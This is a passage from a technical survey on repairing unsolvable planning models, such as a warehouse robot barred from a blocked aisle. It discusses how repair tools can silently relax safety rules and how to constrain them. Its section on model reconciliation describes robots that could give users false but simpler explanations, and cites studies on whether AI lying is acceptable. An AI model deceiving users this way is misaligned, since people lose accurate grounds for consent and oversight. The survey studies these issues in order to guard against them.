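| Correcting the description of an action | The robot can drive over the debris, so it never needed a clear aisle | Trials, or the robot's technical specifications | The engineer responsible for the model |
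| Relaxing a rule | The robot may enter while people are inside | Reasons why the rule's purpose no longer requires it, or why something else matters more | Whoever is responsible for the rule and for the people it protects |

Evidence can show whether a belief is false or an action description is wrong, but evidence alone can't decide whether somebody should clear the aisle or set aside a rule. A robot that isn't allowed into the aisle still needs permission however good its sensors are, and if the aisle is blocked, a manager's approval won't clear it.

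The same edit can often be interpreted in several ways. Deleting `aisle-clear` from the preconditions of `enter` corrects the model if the only obstacle is debris that the robot can cross, but it relaxes a safety rule if the obstacle is a person.

Adding a clear aisle as an effect of the announcement could also be a correction, if people reliably step out when they hear the robot. One successful trial wouldn't establish that they do. If people step out nine times out of ten, the edit is still wrong, because an effect in this kind of model happens every time.

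The 2010 rules' ban on changing goal variables excludes trivial excuses, but it can also exclude a true one. If the robot's positioning system has failed and the robot is already in the aisle, the excluded edit, "the robot is in the aisle", is the right diagnosis, although a full correction would also delete at-dock, which makes two edits.

### Revision and update

Correcting a belief and recording a change in the world can produce the same file. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) call the correction a revision and the record of a change an update. Their examples of updates include a 5% rise in an employee's salary and the effects of a robot's own actions. They argue that the accepted rules for rational revision don't suit updates.

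The two can lead to different conclusions when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of aisles 7 and 8 is blocked, but not which, and then learns that aisle 7 is blocked.

- If a camera has just shown how things already were, this is a revision. The robot discards the possibility that aisle 8 was the blocked one, and concludes that aisle 8 is clear.
- If a forklift has just put a pallet in aisle 7, this is an update. The robot has to apply the change to both possibilities. If aisle 7 was already blocked, aisle 8 is clear. If aisle 8 was the blocked one, both aisles are now blocked.

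A robot that mistakes the update for a revision will conclude that aisle 8 is clear and may drive into an obstacle. Herzig and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, which starts from "exactly one of p and q is true" and then adds the information that p is true.

In the warehouse task, where the initial state is fully known, revision and update both turn {at-dock} into {at-dock, aisle-clear}. The people who run the warehouse still need to know which one occurred, because a revision means the old description was wrong and somebody should check the sensor and perhaps other tasks that relied on it, while an update means the description was right at the time. A repair tool would have to record the reason for an edit separately, because the edited task doesn't contain it.

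*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. But the distinction between a mistaken record and an outdated one doesn't depend on their rules for updating.

### Asking for a clear aisle and assuming one

A revision requires an observation and an update requires an event, so neither justifies adding aisle-clear just because it would make the task solvable. A search for excuses provides neither an observation nor an event. It works backwards from the goal and would add aisle-clear whether the aisle was empty or full of people.

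As a request, the same edit is legitimate, and Göbelbecker and colleagues suggest this use themselves. A safe procedure might look like this:

1. The planner finds that a plan would exist if the aisle were clear.
2. The robot asks the person in charge of the aisle to check it and, if necessary, clear it.
3. That person does so or refuses, perhaps because the aisle is closed off around a chemical spill.
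4. If a sensor or a person confirms that the aisle is clear, the fact goes into the initial state.
5. The planner plans again from the current state.

The request should include checking the aisle, because a fact missing from the initial state counts as false. The initial state is therefore the same whether a sensor detected pallets or no sensor has scanned the aisle yet. The confirmation that the aisle is clear also has to be recent, since somebody may block it again before the robot arrives.

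With the 2010 translation, the plan for the warehouse task would be to set aisle-clear to true and then enter the aisle. The robot has no motor command for setting a fact to true, so a controller that skips steps it can't carry out would drive the robot into the aisle.

### Changes that somebody can carry out

Environment design, a related field, avoids this confusion by treating every edit as a change in the world. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes consider an interested party who wants to influence an agent but can't redesign it, perhaps because it is a person or a robot with fixed hardware. That party changes the agent's surroundings instead.

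In this framework, an agent with preferences and capabilities θ in environment e picks a decision from the set f(θ, e). The interested party makes a change Δ, which produces a new environment e′. The change must come from an admissible set, which reflects costs and other constraints and always includes changing nothing. In the website example, the owner can add, remove and move parts of the user interface, but must stay within the template and keep the main components.

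If G(x, Δ) is the value of decision x to the interested party, the best change when θ is known is the one that achieves

max over Δ of min over x ∈ f(θ, e′) of G(x, Δ).

The criterion uses the minimum because the agent may be indifferent between several decisions, and the interested party can't be sure which one it will pick. Suppose moving a shelf opens two equally short routes for a robot, one of which passes a workbench where people sit. Under this criterion, the supervisor has to judge the move by the route past the workbench. A repair method that checks only whether some acceptable plan exists could evaluate the move by the other route.

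Bercher and colleagues also use a warehouse to explain environment design. The supervisor can move shelves, but the robot can't. They stress that the model is accurate in this setting and that every edit must correspond to a change somebody can make. Many methods therefore start from a given list of possible changes.

Under this requirement, people must say what they would actually do to make each of the five edits. To add aisle-clear, they would move the pallets. To remove the precondition, they might need a robot that can climb over obstacles. To make the announcement clear the aisle, they could install a siren and train workers to leave when they hear it.

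A feasible change can still be unsafe. Two people could carry the robot into the aisle, which would achieve the goal, and anyone with a spanner could take down a safety barrier. People's safety depends on which changes are on the list, so it matters a great deal who writes it.

In some applications, the party considering a change also has the authority to make it. The survey by Pozanco and colleagues mentions traffic authorities deciding whether to build a new road and regulators exploring policy changes. Finding out which rule blocks a desirable outcome is part of a regulator's job. A warehouse robot could run the same search, but it would have to pass the result to someone with the authority to change the rule.

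### Letting users overrule the model

RADAR gives users some of this authority. The user plans a response to a fire, and the system checks the plan and suggests actions. If a suggested plan looks strange, the user can ask for an explanation. RADAR then compares its own model with the one it presumes the user has, and looks for a smallest set of differences that accounts for the plan. The user can approve or reject each difference.

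In the published example, RADAR's model requires an alert to the fire chief before a station sends out rescuers or big engines, and the user doesn't expect either requirement. The user accepts the alert for rescuers but rejects it for big engines. RADAR then makes a new plan without the rejected precondition, and has nothing left to explain if the user asks again.

Grover and colleagues justify the veto on the grounds that the planner's model may be the faulty one. But an engine can physically drive without an alert, so whether it needs one depends on the fire service's protocol. The user may reject the item because they know the protocol requires no alert for engines, which would make the rejection a correction. Or they may reject the same item knowing that the protocol does require an alert, because they want to send the engines anyway.

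This is less worrying in RADAR than it would be in an autonomous robot. A fire commander may well have the authority to do either. RADAR doesn't carry out plans itself, and Grover and colleagues intend it for settings where a person remains in charge and is responsible for the result. Bercher and colleagues add that the user isn't always right, since the planner may have better information about parts of the task. They see the explanation as part of a dialogue about which parts of the model are valid.

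How well people use such a veto is unknown. Grover and colleagues ran their user study on a different system, iPass, which helps graduate students plan their courses. They compared versions with and without plan checking and action suggestions, but didn't test a veto. The course-planning domain does show that many preconditions can be rules. For example, students must complete 30 credits and schedule their thesis defence in the last semester. If a student could reject the 30-credit requirement, the system would accept a plan that doesn't earn them a degree.

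When no plan exists because there are too few resources, RADAR compares the current situation with one in which every resource is available, and looks for the smallest set of changes that would make a plan possible. These changes form an excuse, which RADAR presents to the user as guidance on what to fix, without changing the rules.

### Explanations that depart from the planner's model

A person who approves an edit needs an accurate explanation of what it does. RADAR's explanations come from research on model reconciliation, in which a planner explains a plan by changing the user's model of the task until the plan looks optimal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) required every such change to agree with the planner's own model. They noted that the planner could otherwise give explanations that are false according to that model.

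Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, work out what happens when explanations no longer have to be true. In their example, a person asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why its route is so long. The true explanation takes two changes to the person's map, because rubble blocks the direct routes in two places. A false one, such as "there is no door to the pool", takes only one change, so a robot that prefers the fewest changes would choose it.

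Dropping the requirement that explanations be truthful also makes the space of possible explanations much larger. If two models with 100 conditions each differ in ten of them, a truthful explanation is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those differences. Without the requirement, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's bound grows to about 2²⁰⁰.

A search for a repair seems closer to inventing an explanation than to giving a truthful one. A truthful explanation brings the user's model closer to the planner's, but a repair of an unsolvable task has no correct model to aim for. Any model with a plan counts as a solution, and the search selects the one that requires the smallest change.

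*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a lie as information that the agent knows to be false. A repair usually doesn't meet this definition, because the repair method has no information about whether the change is true or false. But a tool's report is misleading if it says the model wrongly required a clear aisle when the search has only shown that the task is solvable without that requirement.

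People disagree about whether useful falsehoods are acceptable. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a search-and-rescue team in an earthquake-damaged building. One group judged lies between two people, another judged lies by a robot to a person, and a third judged lies by a person to a robot. Across the scenarios, most participants were clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. About 60% approved of giving a robot a false but shorter explanation. Approval fell if a human listener would later find out, but not if a robot would.

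These answers don't determine who may approve a repair, but the same paper's comparison with medicine is helpful. Doctors once commonly kept bad news from patients, and support for this has declined. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor withholds part of the truth, and they cite a 2004 case that went against a surgeon who hadn't mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Similarly, if a tool describes an edit as a sensor correction and a warehouse supervisor approves it, the supervisor hasn't agreed to let robots into aisles where people are working, even if the edit has that effect.

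### The cost of never relaxing a rule

Some rules should be removed. Bercher and colleagues point out that an incorrect model can exclude plans that would work in reality, as well as permit plans that wouldn't. The aisle rule may have been written for a heavier robot with worse brakes, or for a workplace that people no longer use.

Strict safety rules can also make people less safe. If a robot can't bring a first-aid kit into an aisle because an injured person is lying there, the rule defeats its purpose. In the fire example, an engine might wait at the station while someone tries to reach a chief who doesn't answer.

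People may also be tempted to get around a rule that often blocks ordinary work. Somebody may start adding aisle-clear to every problem file without checking the aisle. The precondition then stays in the domain model but no longer prevents anything, and nobody has to justify the change. An open procedure for relaxing the rule would at least record who decided and why.

Banning only one kind of edit may move the change to another part of the model. The 2023 method by Gragera and colleagues never removes a precondition, but its lowest-cost repair of the warehouse task makes the announcement clear the aisle, so the robot still drives in. To protect the rule's purpose, a tool would need to constrain the plans themselves, not just the text of one action.

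Exceptions can be much narrower than deleting a precondition. Suppose entering an aisle requires two facts. The aisle must be passable, which a sensor can establish, and the robot must have permission to enter that aisle, which only the supervisor can grant. The supervisor can then let one robot into one aisle by adding one fact to one task. Deleting the permission precondition from the action schema would lift the rule for every robot and aisle in every task that uses the schema.

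Separating the two facts also makes an excuse easier to judge, because it shows whether somebody should check the aisle or ask the supervisor. But a repair method can add either fact equally easily, and their names don't prevent a program from acting on the result.

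## Can a repair tool be required to preserve safety rules?

If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, loosening edits keep every existing plan of a task. However, they may also permit new plans that a deleted precondition was meant to prevent.

Let a′ be the loosened version of an action a, so that PRE(a′) ⊆ PRE(a), ADD(a) ⊆ ADD(a′) and DEL(a′) ⊆ DEL(a). For any plan of the original task, let sᵢ be the state reached after i actions in the original task, and sᵢ′ the state reached after the same i actions in the loosened task.

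1. Both runs start in the same state, so s₀ ⊆ s₀′.
2. Suppose sᵢ ⊆ sᵢ′, and let a be the next action. It is applicable in sᵢ, so PRE(a′) ⊆ PRE(a) ⊆ sᵢ ⊆ sᵢ′, and a′ is applicable in sᵢ′.
3. The loosened action adds at least as much and deletes at most as much, so sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ sᵢ₊₁′.
4. The last state of the original run contains the goal, so the last state of the loosened run does too.

Adding a fact to the initial state also keeps every old plan valid, because step 1 requires only that s₀ ⊆ s₀′. All five one-edit repairs of the warehouse task therefore loosen it.

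Swapping the two tasks in the proof shows that tightening edits can only remove plans, so they can never make an unsolvable task solvable. A tool that allows no loosening edits therefore cannot repair any task.

Deleting a whole variable, as Welt and colleagues do, is an extreme case of loosening. If a tool deleted aisle-clear, a rule about clear aisles would refer to a fact the model no longer contains.

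### Restricting the permitted edits

One safeguard is to limit what the tool may change. Gigante and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a repair. The user supplies a relation that defines which single changes to a planning task are allowed. A repair is a task that has the required property and can be reached in the fewest allowed changes. If no sequence of allowed changes leads to a task with that property, there is no repair.

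Their own three relations leave effects unchanged, partly to avoid trivial repairs and partly because they want every change to be realistic. A repair that removed all resource consumption from an action would make many tasks solvable, but it might be impossible in practice. They don't consider the restriction permanent, since a user could allow some changes to effects and exclude the implausible ones.

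Users can also add plausibility conditions to the temporal formula that the plans must satisfy:

- A condition on the initial state needs no operators about time, because such a formula refers to the first state. In the delivery task, it could require that the truck isn't at the depot and the butchery simultaneously.
- A condition on the goal has to hold in the plan's last state. The formula identifies that state by the absence of a next one.
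- A condition on an action's preconditions uses an extra fact f_a, which is true immediately after action a and false after any other action. The formula "always, if next f_a, then φ" requires φ to hold whenever the plan is about to use a.

The delivery task shows why the last kind matters. Once the driver starts at the depot, the task has a plan, but suppose the user also wants some plan to take the truck to the coffee shop before the butchery. The model has no road in that direction, so Gigante and colleagues suggest weakening the preconditions of driving. This is harmless if the map omits a road that exists, but if the road is a one-way street, the repaired model lets the truck drive against traffic. A condition requiring a road from the truck's location to its destination would rule out this repair.

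When only one plan has to satisfy the formula, other plans of the repaired task may violate the condition. This is less of a problem in this framework, where each edit to a precondition permits an action in a single state. A smallest repair permits actions only in the states where the chosen plan needs them, and the condition holds in those states. Most repair methods delete a precondition for all states, so they would have to require every plan to satisfy the condition.

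A repair can also be plausible but unsafe. In the warehouse example, banning changes to effects rules out the two edits to announce. Requiring that the robot never be at the dock and in the aisle at once rules out the edit that starts it in the aisle. Of the two remaining repairs, one adds aisle-clear to the initial state and the other deletes it from the preconditions of enter. Both are plausible, since aisles are often clear and some robots can drive over debris, but both send the robot into the aisle when the aisle is actually blocked.

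### Stating the rule separately from the actions

If a safety rule exists only as a precondition, a repair tool can delete it with a single edit. Sheng and Bercher let users state rules as constraints outside the action definitions. Each constraint consists of an initial state, a goal, a temporal logic pattern φ and one of four types. Let L(P) be the set of non-empty plans for that initial state and goal, and L(φ) the set of action sequences that match φ.

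| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | L(φ) ⊆ L(P) | Announcing and then entering must work |
| Negative | L(P) ∩ L(φ) = ∅ | No plan may enter without an earlier announcement |
| Existential | L(P) ∩ L(φ) ≠ ∅ | At least one plan must use enter |
| Universal | L(P) ⊆ L(φ) | Every plan must announce before it enters |

The negative and universal examples express the same rule. In full temporal logic, requiring every plan to match a pattern is the same as forbidding any plan that matches the pattern's negation.

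A universal constraint, such as one requiring all plans to be safe, is not enough by itself, because an unsolvable task has no plans and therefore satisfies it. Given only that constraint, a tool could correctly return the unsolvable warehouse task unchanged. The user has to add an existential constraint, with the same initial state and goal, that requires at least one plan.

Other tasks that use the same model may also need existential constraints. Sheng and Bercher permit tightening edits, so a tool could enforce a rule about aisle 7 by disabling an action that the robots need everywhere else.

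Their block-stacking example shows how easily a rule can become too strict. It is meant to stop a robot from picking up a second block before dropping the first. The constraint is universal, its goal is empty, and its pattern is

G(pick → X(¬pick U drop)),

where G means "always", X "next" and U "until". With an empty goal, every sequence that the robot can execute counts as a plan, including one that ends immediately after a pick. That sequence violates the pattern, because no drop follows. Read literally, the constraint therefore forbids picking up any block, and a tool could satisfy it by making pick impossible. The pattern G(pick → ¬X(¬drop U pick)) forbids only a second pick without a drop in between. An existential constraint that requires some plan to pick up a block would have exposed the mistake.

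### Rules about actions and rules about states

Sheng and Bercher's patterns refer to actions, while Gigante and colleagues' patterns refer to states. Sheng and Bercher chose actions because a log of what a robot did is often more reliable than a record of everything that was true at the time. They describe combining the two approaches as a natural next step.

Patterns over actions alone can't express every difference that matters in the warehouse. Adding aisle-clear to the initial state allows the robot to announce itself any number of times and then enter. Deleting aisle-clear from the preconditions of enter allows exactly the same sequences. No rule about those sequences can accept one repair and reject the other, even though only the first repair makes the model list the aisle as clear.

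A tightening edit never breaks a universal rule about actions, since every plan it leaves was already a plan, but it can break a rule about states. Suppose the aisle is clear and the rule is "always, if at-aisle, then announced". If an edit stops the announce action from making announced true, the robot can still announce itself and enter, but announced stays false, so the same behaviour now violates the rule.

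### Testing whether a forbidden state is reachable

To check whether a rule can be broken, the user can give a planner a second task with the same actions and initial state, but with the forbidden state as the goal. For the rule to hold, this second task must be unsolvable.

Pozanco and colleagues report that researchers have used this test on computer networks and cryptographic protocols. An expert reads the plan the planner finds and changes the system by hand. Closing one route can open another, so the expert may have to repeat this many times. Planning task shielding automates the process by looking for the smallest set of tightening edits that makes the second task unsolvable.

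They propose three approaches:

- ALLMIN lists all plans that never visit a state twice, then uses an optimisation program to find the fewest edits that block every one.
- A search tries sets of edits. After each attempt, a planner looks for a remaining plan, and the next edit must change one of that plan's actions and stop the plan from working. Breadth-first search tries smaller sets first, so it finds a smallest solution if it finishes. Depth-first search follows one series of edits as far as a fixed limit before trying another.
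- AGA, the fast method, doesn't search. For each fact in the forbidden goal that is false at the start, it counts the actions that add the fact. It then picks the fact with the fewest such actions and deletes it from their effects.

The tests covered 90 tasks, of which 40 were synthetic and 50 came from five standard planning domains. Each attempt had a 30-minute limit.

| Method | Tasks made unsolvable |
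|---|---|
| AGA | 90 |
| ALLMIN, limited to 100 plans | 49 |
| Depth-first search, up to 15 edits | 43 |
| Breadth-first search | 42 |

AGA was also the fastest, but on the synthetic tasks it used on average 47.8% more edits than the optimum. ALLMIN returned too few edits on 50 tasks when limited to ten plans, and ran out of memory on 43 when the limit was far higher. Pozanco and colleagues also tried a version of the search that treated longer plans and longer planning times as signs of progress towards unsolvability, but it did no better than the simpler searches.

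The researchers write that the full version of ALLMIN is guaranteed to block all plans, but this guarantee seems to have a gap. Suppose someone can reach a forbidden room by signing a form and then entering. Entering requires a signed form and a valid badge, and the badge is valid at the start. Another action renews the badge. Renewing a valid badge changes nothing, so ALLMIN's list of plans without repeated states contains only signing and then entering. ALLMIN could block that plan by making signing the form invalidate the badge. But someone could then reach the room by signing the form, renewing the badge and entering. The researchers did run a planner on every edited task as a check, and a repair tool should do the same.

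### What a shield can damage

Making a state unreachable in the model is easy if nothing else has to keep working. In the approval workflow from the first section, no application should be both approved and escalated. One fix that Pozanco and colleagues mention is to delete "escalated" from the effects of the escalation action, which makes the combination impossible but also prevents the workflow from ever recording an escalation. Their other fix, allowing direct approval only for a client marked as safe, seems closer to the workflow's purpose.

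Some repairs from the experiments were odder. One repair in block stacking added on(d, d) to an action's preconditions, which made the action unusable because block d cannot stand on itself. Another, in a satellite domain, required an instrument to be calibrated before its only calibration action could take place. Pozanco and colleagues point out that users can prevent repairs like the first by restricting the allowed edits.

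For a robot, it also matters which part of an action the shield changes. In an office workflow, the action definitions may be the rules that the software enforces, so changing them changes what can happen. The effects of a robot's action only describe what happens in the world. If a shield deletes at-aisle from the effects of enter, the robot never reaches the aisle in the model, but the real robot still drives in when it executes enter. Adding a precondition can prevent this, because the robot's controller can refuse to start an action whose precondition is false. A shield for a robot should normally add preconditions that the controller can check, and leave correct effects alone.

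The formal definition of shielding requires only that the forbidden state be unreachable. A repair tool has to give the real task a plan while keeping the forbidden task unsolvable. It could propose a repair, run a planner on the forbidden task, and treat any plan the planner finds as a negative plan that the next repair must reject. The proof at the start of this section would shorten the search, because once a loosening repair makes the forbidden state reachable, further loosening can't make it unreachable again. The tool can discard every larger repair that adds only loosening edits to that one.

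### Testing the whole plan or every possible step

A test for forbidden states can also be too strict. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that such a test may find action sequences that no planner would return for the real goal. Designers who try to block those sequences may restrict the model unnecessarily. Shrinah and Eder propose searching for a plan that reaches the real goal but breaks the rule on the way. The model passes only if no such plan exists.

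In the microwave example, starting the oven with the door open leads to an error state. A test for that state finds this one-step sequence. But if the goal is to heat food, the sequence is not a plan, because the oven heats only if someone closes the door first.

Their larger example is a diver who has to photograph an underwater cave. Each swim and each photograph uses up a tank of oxygen. The rule is that the diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, with no full tank at hand. Shrinah and Eder ran four versions of the test:

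| What the test looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Any violation of the rule | The diver swims in with one tank and drowns |
| A violation and a photograph | The diver takes two tanks, gets the photograph and drowns |
| A violation, a photograph and a return to the surface | The diver returns safely, then dives again and drowns |
| The same, but stopping once the goal is reached | Nothing |

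They conclude that the model is safe for the complete goal. This holds only if someone included the return to the surface in the goal. If the goal is only the photograph, the fatal plan in the second row is valid.

The result holds for one initial state and one goal, as Shrinah and Eder acknowledge. It also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary steps, but many planners do. An unfinished plan can also be dangerous if a robot breaks down or receives a new goal halfway.

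Sheng and Bercher's constraints can express both kinds of test. A universal constraint with the real goal covers only sequences that reach that goal, while one with an empty goal covers every sequence the robot could execute from the given start. The empty goal seems the better default when a repair changes an action schema that many tasks share. Checking only the sequences that reach the goal makes more sense for a single task with a fixed goal, especially if the stricter test would block ordinary work.

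### The aisle rule and the five repairs

The rule that the aisle must be clear just before the robot enters it can be written in two ways. One follows the pattern by Gigante and colleagues and refers to the action: "always, if the robot is about to use enter, then aisle-clear". The other refers to the robot's arrival: "always, if the robot is not in the aisle now but is there in the next state, then aisle-clear". The table shows how the five warehouse repairs fare if every plan must obey the rule. The last column adds the condition that the robot is never in two places at once.

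| Repair | Rule about using enter | Rule about arriving | One place at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial state gains aisle-clear | passes | passes | passes |
| enter no longer requires aisle-clear | fails | fails | passes |
| announce adds aisle-clear | passes | passes | passes |
| announce adds at-aisle | passes | fails | fails |
| The initial state gains at-aisle | passes | passes | fails |

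The rule about using `enter` misses the repair that changes `announce` so that it moves the robot into the aisle, because the resulting plan doesn't contain `enter`. A safety rule should therefore describe the dangerous event itself, not just the action that normally causes it.

Two repairs pass every test but send the robot into the blocked aisle. They pass because they make aisle-clear true in the model without anyone clearing the aisle. A temporal rule can check only the facts in the model, so a repair that may change those facts can satisfy the rule without making anything safer.

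Recording the danger as a second fact means a repair needs one more edit to falsify the initial state, but it can still do so. Suppose the initial state also contains aisle-blocked, and the forbidden state is one where at-aisle and aisle-blocked are both true. All five repairs now fail, because none of them removes aisle-blocked. But a repair that adds aisle-clear to the initial state and removes aisle-blocked still passes.

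### Protecting the facts behind a rule

The tool therefore must not change the facts that a rule depends on. For aisle-clear, this ban has to cover its value in the initial state and every add or delete effect that mentions it. If the ban left out delete effects, a tool could stop parking a pallet in the aisle from making aisle-clear false.

In the four-fact warehouse, this ban and the rule about arriving rule out every repair except one that starts the robot in the aisle. The fact aisle-clear is false at the start, no action adds it, and the tool may not change either condition, so aisle-clear is false in every state that any repaired model can reach. A plan that starts with the robot outside the aisle and ends with it inside must therefore include an arrival that breaks the rule. The 2010 ban on changing goal variables also rules out starting the robot in the aisle, so no set of permitted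 edits can make the task solvable.

In larger models, protecting the fact itself may not be enough. Suppose a forklift action removes pallets and makes aisle-clear true, but it requires a driver and no driver is on duty. A tool could add a driver to the initial state without changing aisle-clear. The new plan would use the forklift to clear the aisle before the robot enters, although nobody is there to drive it. The protection should therefore also cover the forklift action's preconditions and the facts they mention. Göbelbecker and colleagues trace the same dependencies backwards to find facts worth changing, so a search for excuses is likely to suggest changing the facts that need protection.

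Protecting more facts leaves fewer that the tool can repair. Some protected facts will be wrong, perhaps because a sensor missed that the aisle was clear, and a person will have to correct them. This seems acceptable if only a few safety-related facts are protected, but protecting most of a model would be impractical.

Assigning a high cost to changing a safety fact protects it less well than banning the change. Welt and colleagues suggest letting their method change goal variables at a higher cost if no other correction exists. This may be sensible for a goal that the user is willing to give up in part. But a tool that must always return a repair will change a safety fact at any finite cost if no other repair exists, which is when the protection matters most.

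The tool must therefore be able to report that no permitted repair exists. The definition by Gigante and colleagues already allows this answer, and the quick test by Welt and colleagues can detect some of the cases where it applies. The tool can still report that a plan would exist if aisle-clear were true, and explain why it may not make that change. The supervisor then knows which aisle to check, and the model stays unchanged until someone has checked the aisle.
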